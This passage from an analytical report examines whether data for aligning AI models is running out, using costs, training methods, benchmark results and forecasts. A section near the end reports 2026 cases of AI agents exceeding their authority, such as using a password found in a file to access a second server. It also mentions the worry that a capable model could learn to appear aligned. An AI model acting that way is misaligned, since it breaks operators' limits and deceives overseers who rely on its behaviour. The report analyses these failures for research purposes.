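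At that rate, an example that takes four hours costs $600, and 10,000 of them cost $6 million. Jiang and colleagues paid $38.57 for 100,000 pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote. OpenAI, which brings in about $10 billion a quarter according to Mediasat, can easily afford the $6 million, but a university group can't.

Even the large suppliers produce little compared with users. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That buys about 18,000 hours of work a day. Even if every hour produced one finished example, a day's output would be less than a five-hundredth of the 10 million new requests in the estimate above.

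Collecting data on a whole occupation would cost far more. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, which would yield about 300 years of experience. If a developer paid them Project Mercury's rate for 40 hours a week, this would cost roughly $100 million per job.

The bankers are teaching a skill, though, and alignment may need far fewer examples. LIMA learned to hold a conversation from only 30 dialogues. Who writes the examples matters more than how many there are. A doctor can write an answer that claims no more than the evidence supports, and can recognise when a model's confident answer claims too much. A few thousand such examples at $600 each would cost a few million dollars, so the price is more likely to keep some developers from improving their models this way than to stop all of them.

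Companies also hold records of expert work, so no one has to write this data from scratch. Most refuse to share them, since a competitor could then buy a model that had learned from their expertise. Forethought expects companies to eventually share their records in return for high prices or exclusive use of the trained model. This forecast is for a time when AI is far more valuable than it is today, and Forethought acknowledges that some companies may still refuse.

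### A test in place of a response

It is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Developers take advantage of this in reinforcement learning by building environments, each with a task, somewhere for the model to carry it out, and a test of the result.

A bug report with no written fix is useless for instruction tuning but can be used for reinforcement learning. The developer needs a copy of the faulty program and a test that fails while the bug is present and passes once it is fixed. The model writes its own fixes and is rewarded for those that pass the test. According to Forethought, the start-up Mechanize builds difficult environments from real software in this way.

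Developers can reuse each problem many times, as Tan and colleagues found, but new environments still seem to be worth having. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes tasks in which a model operates a computer and a program checks the outcome. The researchers trained the same model on sets of 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 different tasks. Larger sets gave better results throughout training, and the run with 12,000 tasks showed no sign of levelling off.

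Reinforcement learning can also make up for a shortage of written examples. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The researchers tuned the model on worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning, using the same pool of questions for both.

| Questions in the pool | Accuracy after tuning | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
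|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 79.1% | 86.9% |
| 8,700 | 86.3% | 88.7% |

The model did slightly better with 2,700 questions and both stages than with 8,700 questions and tuning alone. For this task, adding a way to check answers helped about as much as tripling the number of examples. This is an easy case, however, because every answer could be compared with a known one.

### Turning web text into checkable tasks

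People write most environments by hand, which is slow. In *Webscale-RL*, Cen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that data sets for reinforcement learning hold fewer than 10 billion tokens, while pretraining sets hold more than a trillion. To close this gap, they use models to convert ordinary documents into questions with short answers that are easy to check.

An article about descaling kettles would go through four steps:

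1. A model checks that the article is informative and makes sense by itself. A page made up mostly of menus would fail.
2. A model assigns the article to a subject and picks up to three kinds of reader, perhaps a tenant and a chemistry teacher.
3. For each reader, GPT-4.1 writes questions with short answers. The teacher might ask which acid in lemon juice dissolves limescale, and the answer would be "citric acid".
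4. Another model confirms that the article supports the answer and that the question doesn't give it away.

About a million documents yielded 1.2 million pairs. Cen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small pretrained model, with reinforcement learning on 150,000 of the pairs. For comparison, they continued pretraining Qwen2.5-3B on a million documents, including those behind the questions. They also tried three methods of cleaning those documents first, and the table shows the best one. They also trained each of these models on 10,000 worked examples, either before or after this training. The average covers seven tests, four of which are in the table.

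| Model | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench) | Maths (MATH500) | Code (EvalPlus) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.8 | 41.2 | 47.6 | 57.3 | 47.6 |
| Continued pretraining | 39.9 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 57.8 | 48.3 |
| Continued pretraining, cleaned text | 39.9 | 46.0 | 44.4 | 57.6 | 48.7 |
| Webscale-RL | 43.7 | 48.3 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 58.7 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 58.2 |

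The documents came from public corpora, so Qwen2.5 had probably seen many of them already. That would explain why training on them again had so little effect, and it again suggests that a page can still be useful after a model has pretrained on it.

The paper's most quoted result is that reinforcement learning needs up to 100 times fewer tokens than continued pretraining. Training on questions made from about 10 million tokens of text raised the model's MMLU-Pro score as much as continued pretraining on a billion. But Cen and colleagues count only the tokens in the source documents, not those the model wrote while attempting the questions. The model attempted each question several times, and another model graded every attempt, which they acknowledge was expensive. The method doesn't necessarily save computing, but it reduces the amount of source text needed, which matters more to a developer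 who is short of text.

None of the seven tests measures alignment. Cen and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning made the model much better at following instructions, while models given only continued pretraining sometimes failed to start answering. They added the 10,000 worked examples to offset this difference, so the scores can't show how large the effect was.

Requiring short answers excludes a lot of good text, such as proofs and long explanations. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) turns such text into multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 hides an important step in a passage and writes several plausible but wrong replacements. The model in training has to choose the real step, and a program can check its choice just by comparing letters.

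One source passage is a textbook answer about adding ammonia to copper sulfate. GPT-5 removed the equation for ammonia reacting with water and wrote alternatives that differ from it by a charge or a product. The same method produced over 700,000 tasks from mathematics forums, textbooks, and programming problems without tests.

They built the set because older problems had become less useful for training. After more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on 136,000 problems, one small model could still learn from only about a quarter of them, because it either always solved or always failed each of the others. It could learn from about 70% of the new tasks. Further training on the old problems alone raised its science scores by 0.13 points, compared with 3.48 points when the new tasks were added.

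A stronger model, with 4 billion parameters, stopped benefiting from the old problems much sooner. Its average score stalled after about 300 training steps and ended 0.79 points lower, but rose by 2.27 points with the new tasks. If better models use up problems faster, developers will need a continuing supply of harder tasks, however carefully they reuse the old ones.

Every task needs a passage with some reasoning in it, so Lu and colleagues overstate the supply of tasks when they call it "unlimited". But they made 180,000 tasks from messy web pages about cybersecurity, a field with no open data of this kind. Training on them for 100 steps raised scores on three benchmarks by 4.44 points.

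### Goals a program can't check

This approach best suits the alignment goal of obeying explicit constraints, such as word limits. Twenty such constraints give 1,140 combinations of three, and a developer can attach any of them to any suitable request from a chat log, so examples of this kind can hardly run out. The tests are narrow, though, and a check for 100 words will pass any response of that length, even if it is nonsense.

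Honesty is harder to reward than it looks, even when a program knows the correct answer. Webscale-RL gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, so a model with any chance *p* of guessing correctly does better to guess. If a wrong answer cost 1 point and an admission of ignorance cost nothing, guessing would earn on average

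$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

which is positive only when *p* is above one half. A model trained this way should learn to admit ignorance when it is more likely to be wrong than right. The same million questions could therefore teach bluffing or candour, depending on the scoring rule, and collecting more of them wouldn't change which.

A letter of condolence or a tactful refusal has no single correct answer to check against. *ARES* (2026) describes a pipeline that converts documents into questions with rubrics, which are weighted lists of things a good answer should do. A rubric for a question about a diagnosis might give three points for naming the main risk, two for saying when to see a doctor and one for plain language. This extends reinforcement learning to long answers, but another model usually judges whether each item is met, and that model can be fooled. A list of points also can't fully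 describe kindness. Golden Goose's method could turn an advice column into a quiz, but it has a similar limit, because picking the kindest of nine sentences isn't the same as writing one.

### Who can get the new data

A company with a popular chatbot has all three sources. It sees what people ask, can pay specialists to answer the requests its model handles badly, and can build tests for the rest. For such a company the fourth premise is false, at least for the behaviours it can recognise and is willing to pay for. These companies also differ in how many users they have. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, according to Mediasat, a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

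For user conversations, open projects have WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. By the earlier estimate, ChatGPT users take about a minute and a half to start as many conversations as the original WildChat contains. Open projects are better off with checkable tasks, because researchers often publish them. Salesforce, where most of the Webscale-RL team works, released the project's code and data. But the Webscale-RL questions were generated by GPT-4.1 and the Golden Goose tasks by GPT-5, so open projects still depend on companies whose prices and terms they don't control. Because public forums are shrinking as well, more of the new data now starts out privately held.

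The contrast is sharpest for languages with little text on the web. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have increased their share fastest since July 2023.

In mid-2025, ChatGPT received about 3.6 messages a day for every weekly user. If Burmese speakers write as often as everyone else, a million weekly users who speak Burmese would send about 3.6 million messages a day, more than all the turns in the original WildChat across all languages. OpenAI may therefore have a better record of what Burmese speakers want from a chatbot than the public web will ever provide, while a university in Yangon has almost none of this data.

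Good responses are scarcer than requests even for OpenAI. Someone has to find Burmese-speaking doctors and lawyers to write or grade the responses, and adapt the automatic tests. Burmese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program can't check even a word limit until someone builds a tool to split the text into words.

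## What scarcity would mean for scaling and for forecasts

If the claim is true, a developer has a fixed set of examples and can only reuse them. We can roughly estimate how much its model could still improve if we know how fast scores rise with more data and how much repeating examples can add.

### A gain of about 1.2 steps

Assume that every tenfold increase in data raises a model's score on some alignment test by the same number of points, much as WebR's scores rose up to 100,000 pairs. Then

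$$S = a + b \log_{10} D$$

where *S* is the score, *D* is the effective amount of data, *a* is a constant and *b* is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase, or step. According to the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to pretraining, repetition can make a data set worth at most about 16 times its size. Since $\log_{10} 16 \approx 1.2$, repetition adds 1.2 steps in total. If a step is worth 5 points, a model that scores 60 after one epoch could reach 66 and would then stop improving.

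Most of this gain comes early. Four epochs give 0.57 of a step and sixteen give 1.02. A developer that already tunes for two epochs, as Olmo 3's did, has gained 0.29 of a step and can gain about 0.91 more.

Rewriting existing examples raises the limit. Suppose the developer turns each example into ten rewritten pairs, each worth half as much as a new example. The originals and the rewritten pairs together are then worth six times the originals alone, or 0.78 of a step, and more if the developer can also repeat the rewritten pairs. New data also raises the limit every year.

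| What the developer does | Effective data, as a multiple of the original set | Steps gained |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats for 4 epochs | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Repeats without limit | 16 | 1.2 |
| Rewrites each example ten times, without repeating | 6 | 0.8 |
| Rewrites and repeats | 96 | 2.0 |
| Repeats, while the set grows 10% a year for five years | 26 | 1.4 |
| Repeats, while the set grows 2.5-fold a year for five years | 1,560 | 3.2 |

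Epoch AI estimates that text on the web grows by up to 10% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 24 years. Training data sets have grown by an average of 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence on AI. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years, and everything repetition can add equals about three years of the growth that developers were used to.

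The dataset may also grow by a constant amount each year instead of by a percentage. If users and paid experts supplied as many examples each year as the original set contained, the first tenfold increase would take nine years and the second another ninety.

All of these inputs are assumptions. The value of a rewritten pair is a guess, and nobody has measured *b* for alignment in general. LIMA's plateau suggests *b* may be close to zero for helpfulness as judges perceive it. The limit of 16 comes from pretraining, and repetition behaved very differently when Kopiczko and colleagues tried it in instruction tuning.

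The calculation also treats examples as interchangeable, so it accounts only for a shortage in their number. In FineInstructions, ten times as many documents yielded about 1.7 times as many templates. If a score depended on the number of templates, the tenfold increase in documents would raise it by about a quarter of a step.

### Measured instruction following from 2024 to 2026

Someone who believed in 2024 that the data had run out should have expected instruction following to improve modestly as developers got more out of their old examples, and then plateau.

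IFEval is a poor test of this prediction because leading models already score close to its maximum. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found that even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%, and argued that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. They built a replacement, IFBench, which attaches 58 new types of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question, to unreleased requests from real WildChat users.

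| Date | Model | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Below 50% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5 Haiku | 54.3% to 58.6% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| May 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| November 2026 | Grok 4.3 | 83.3% |

The May scores come from a post by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and the November score comes from the *IFBench Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. There are no scores from 2024 because the test didn't exist yet.

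The top score rose sharply and then barely changed for six months, as the claim predicts. But the rise looks too large for reuse to explain. In July 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 apparently beat the best model that Pyatkin and colleagues had trained, which scored 54.7%, so the top score has since risen by at most about 29 points. For reuse to explain all of that, a step would have to add about 24 points, whereas ten times as much SynthQuestions data raised a model's AlpacaEval score by only 3 or 4. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the two tests differ.

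The plateau is weak evidence too. IFBench has 300 prompts, so 0.4 points is about one prompt. Developers may also be putting their effort elsewhere. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers invest heavily in coding and tool use, and that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product.

Pyatkin and colleagues got such gains another way, by taking requests from Tulu 3's public tuning data, adding constraints that a program could check, and using reinforcement learning to reward a model for meeting them. The constraints came from IFEval and from 29 new handwritten types, none of which appears in IFBench. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model improved from 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench. Training on a wider variety of constraints helped the model with unfamiliar ones, and *VerIF* (2025) also found that training on five types of constraint improved performance on others.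 Pyatkin and colleagues used old requests, as the claim's conclusion requires, but the 29 constraint types and the programs to check them were new.

The training can also make an assistant less helpful, even as it scores higher on following constraints. A closely related version of the model fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice, models trained this way tended to follow the rule but write a worse recipe.

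Harder tests leave much more room for improvement. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads one to three constraints over conversations of four to ten turns and requires the last answer to meet all of them. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Most of the constraint types came from IFBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%. Most models succeeded only about a third as often with three constraints as with one. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) similarly reports that models that meet 45% of individual constraints may meet all the constraints in a prompt only 12% of the time.

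Developers can generate combinations of format rules almost without limit, so these low scores are not a sign that data is running out. Xu and colleagues kept a task in the test only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could solve it at least once in eight attempts, so the strongest models can meet these demands some of the time but need to become more reliable. Letting a model reason before answering helps, and raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%. This may also explain some of the rise on IFBench, since many of the 2026 scores are for models that reason first.

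Capability records from the same years can't settle the matter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis' general capability index in May 2026, yet scored below 59% on IFBench. A company can make rapid progress in mathematics and little in following instructions, or the reverse. IFBench also doesn't measure honesty or refusals.

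### Forecasts about data in general

Most published forecasts concern capability and pretraining data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers continued exponential growth in data feasible until about 2030 and says the supply after that is unclear. It includes four OECD scenarios for 2030: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Limited data is one of several causes of the slower scenario, while the continued-progress scenario assumes no serious data shortage before 2030. The report treats all four as plausible, so it can't be used to predict when a shortage would begin.

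It also puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens, a thirtieth of Epoch AI's effective stock. Epoch AI's allowance for repetition and its wider definition of usable text probably explain part of the difference. Images and video could supply far more tokens, but they would do little to relieve a shortage of instruction-following data, because footage of a street, for example, contains no request or response.

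The report's warning about generated data matters more for alignment. Errors may compound over successive generations where answers are hard to check, as in creative writing and strategic planning. The report describes training separate models to check the answers as largely theoretical. But the research on model collapse showed that the danger is much smaller when developers keep their human examples.

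*From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise lists a shortage of pretraining data first among the possible obstacles to more powerful AI. It gives a more optimistic assessment of ways around the shortage, particularly simulations and reinforcement learning, because developers can do more of both by spending more on computing.

### Forethought's argument that shortages slow progress without stopping it

Forethought published the most detailed argument about what data shortages would do to the pace of progress in September 2026. It concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and make it go faster and faster. The argument has three main premises:

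1. Progress in AI software consists of getting the same capability from less computing and less data. An explosion driven by software therefore doesn't need a growing supply of data.
2. AI systems will discover a way of learning that needs no more data than a person does. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times more tokens than a person ever processes, but people are proof that a learner can manage with less.
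3. Once models surpass human experts, developers can no longer improve their data by drawing on what experts know. This makes every later stage of progress harder, but by about the same proportion each time.

In Forethought's example, the first stage takes four months and the second takes one if there is no shortage. A 50% handicap stretches these to six months and one and a half, so progress still accelerates. The essay's author would be surprised if shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long.

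The third premise needs more support. Checking a model's work may get harder as the work moves further beyond what people understand, which would increase the handicap. In the example, the handicap would have to grow from 50% to 500% before the second stage took as long as the first. But the example's numbers are invented. If the two stages took four months and three months without the handicap, it would only have to grow from 50% to 100%.

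The second premise looks weakest. A reader of the essay objected that good research judgement in a changing field may itself require learning from few examples about as well as a person does. If so, the explosion can't start without the discovery it is supposed to produce. In reply to a similar objection, Forethought says that AI systems could make up for this weakness through speed, numbers and constant checking. It also admits it is unclear how much better language models have become at learning from limited data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, expects a solution to come quickly.

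Forethought is less confident about the period before any explosion. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly, developers may have to create data for most parts of AI research, including judging which experiments are worth running. Forethought accepts that this could cause a significant delay.

Even if the argument is right, it applies to capability and not to alignment. It assumes that hard problems are easier to check than to solve, which is less often true of tact or of honesty about things nobody can verify. Capability could therefore improve faster while alignment lags for lack of reliable ways to judge it.

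### Thousands of hours of human feedback

*How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, a 2022 post on a forum for AI safety researchers, raises a question whose answer affects how developers should work. If they need few examples, they can examine each one closely and perhaps consult the public about it, but if they need many, they have to delegate the work and guard against careless or malicious contributors. As an example of delegation on this scale, a commenter cited Google's search engine, for which thousands of professional raters follow a 200-page handbook.

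The post gives reasons to expect either answer. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and a model that fully understood what people intend might need little more than an instruction to do it. But a reward carries very little information, and models trained from scratch can need tens or hundreds of millions of attempts to master a simple video game. Developers may also have more to specify about how models should behave as the models take on harder, more specialised work.

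At the time of the post, developers who trained models on human preferences typically used thousands of hours of human feedback. One commenter on the post thought a few hundred hours would be a good target. The post's author also hoped the long-run need would be small, but thought developers could afford well over a hundred times what they were then using, because they would probably be willing to spend more than 1% of their training costs on alignment.

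We can check this estimate against more recent prices. We use 5,000 hours as the yardstick and $85 an hour as the cost, roughly the average that Mercor reported paying its specialists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, and of a next-generation run at $1 billion to $10 billion. One per cent of $500 million buys about 59,000 hours, or 12 times the yardstick. A hundred times the yardstick would cost $42.5 million, which is 1% of a $4.25 billion run. The estimate is therefore too generous for a $500 million run but reasonable for the largest future runs. A large company wouldn't find it hard to recruit the people, since 500,000 hours is about four weeks of work for the specialists that Mercor already pays.

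Other commenters doubted that the amount of data was the main issue. Some argued that many models could fit the same training data equally well, but only some would behave well in new situations. Another objection was that an already very capable model might learn to appear aligned. The post's author replied to the first objection that the post was about whether training favours the right behaviour, which is a separate question from how that behaviour carries over to new situations.

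Anthropic's advice conversations and the automated researcher's small data set suggest that a small amount of data can be enough to prevent known failures. In both cases, the developers already had a test that detected the failure. Neither result shows how much data it would take to prevent failures that nobody has thought to test for, and no source establishes how much data alignment will need in the long run.

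### Agents that exceed their authority

In 2026, AI developers reported that agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools) had done things they weren't authorised to do. This is an alignment failure even in the modest sense, because the agents didn't keep within their limits. Whether more data would have prevented it depends on the cause.

An agent with permission to test one server might find a password for a second server in a file and use it. One explanation is that the agent never trained on a case in which the right response to a useful discovery was to stop and ask. The public web is a poor source of such cases, because people rarely publish step-by-step records of shortcuts they chose not to take. But a developer could build practice environments around such cases and reward agents that stay within their permissions.

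Another possible explanation is that training rewards the agent for finishing the task and ignores how it does so, which may teach it to treat limits as obstacles. The tiramisu recipe shows the same problem on a small scale, since training rewarded following the rule and the recipe suffered. More examples of good conduct might do little if the reward still favours something else. When Chen and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy in a small model, changing the training objective helped more than freedom to choose the data.

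The agent might also lose track of a limit it received hours earlier. Xu and colleagues found that models violated early constraints no more often than recent ones, but their conversations had at most ten turns. They cite another benchmark, SEQUOR, on which accuracy falls over conversations of 50 turns, and an agent may take far more steps than that. Or the operator may never have stated the limit clearly, in which case the model's training is not at fault.

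A developer could test the first two explanations by training an agent to respect limits in software tasks, then checking whether it also does so in a different kind of task, such as purchasing. If violations fell there too, missing coverage was probably a large part of the problem. If violations came back after more training that rewarded only finished tasks, the reward would be the more likely cause.

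No published source seems to settle which explanation fits the 2026 cases. To tell, outsiders would need the training data and reward rules for the models involved, which companies rarely publish. Even if the cause was missing coverage, the web never had the missing examples, so the cases wouldn't support the claim that developers have used up the web's supply.

### What would raise or lower confidence in the claim

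These observations would make the claim more likely to be true:

- A search for unused advice, difficult conversations and refusals on the web, as thorough as the search by Yue and colleagues for exam questions, finds very few.
- New human-written examples keep improving honesty or refusals, while the same number of rewritten or model-generated examples doesn't.
- Companies with large chat logs and expert budgets stop improving on a new instruction-following test with unpublished constraints, even though they are trying to.

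These would make it less likely:

- Models improve on such a test while the number of human-written examples in their training stays the same.
- Agents trained on constructed cases respect limits in kinds of work that their training didn't include, and still do so after further training.
- Projects without chat logs match the large companies on honesty and refusals by using public documents and checkable tasks.

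The most informative result would come from a controlled experiment, which nobody seems to have published. A developer would tune separate copies of one model on new human examples, repeated old ones, rewritten ones and generated ones, with the same amount of training for each, then test them all on honesty, refusals and unfamiliar constraints. A higher score in mathematics or coding shouldn't change anyone's view, and neither should a new forecast of when pretraining text will run out.
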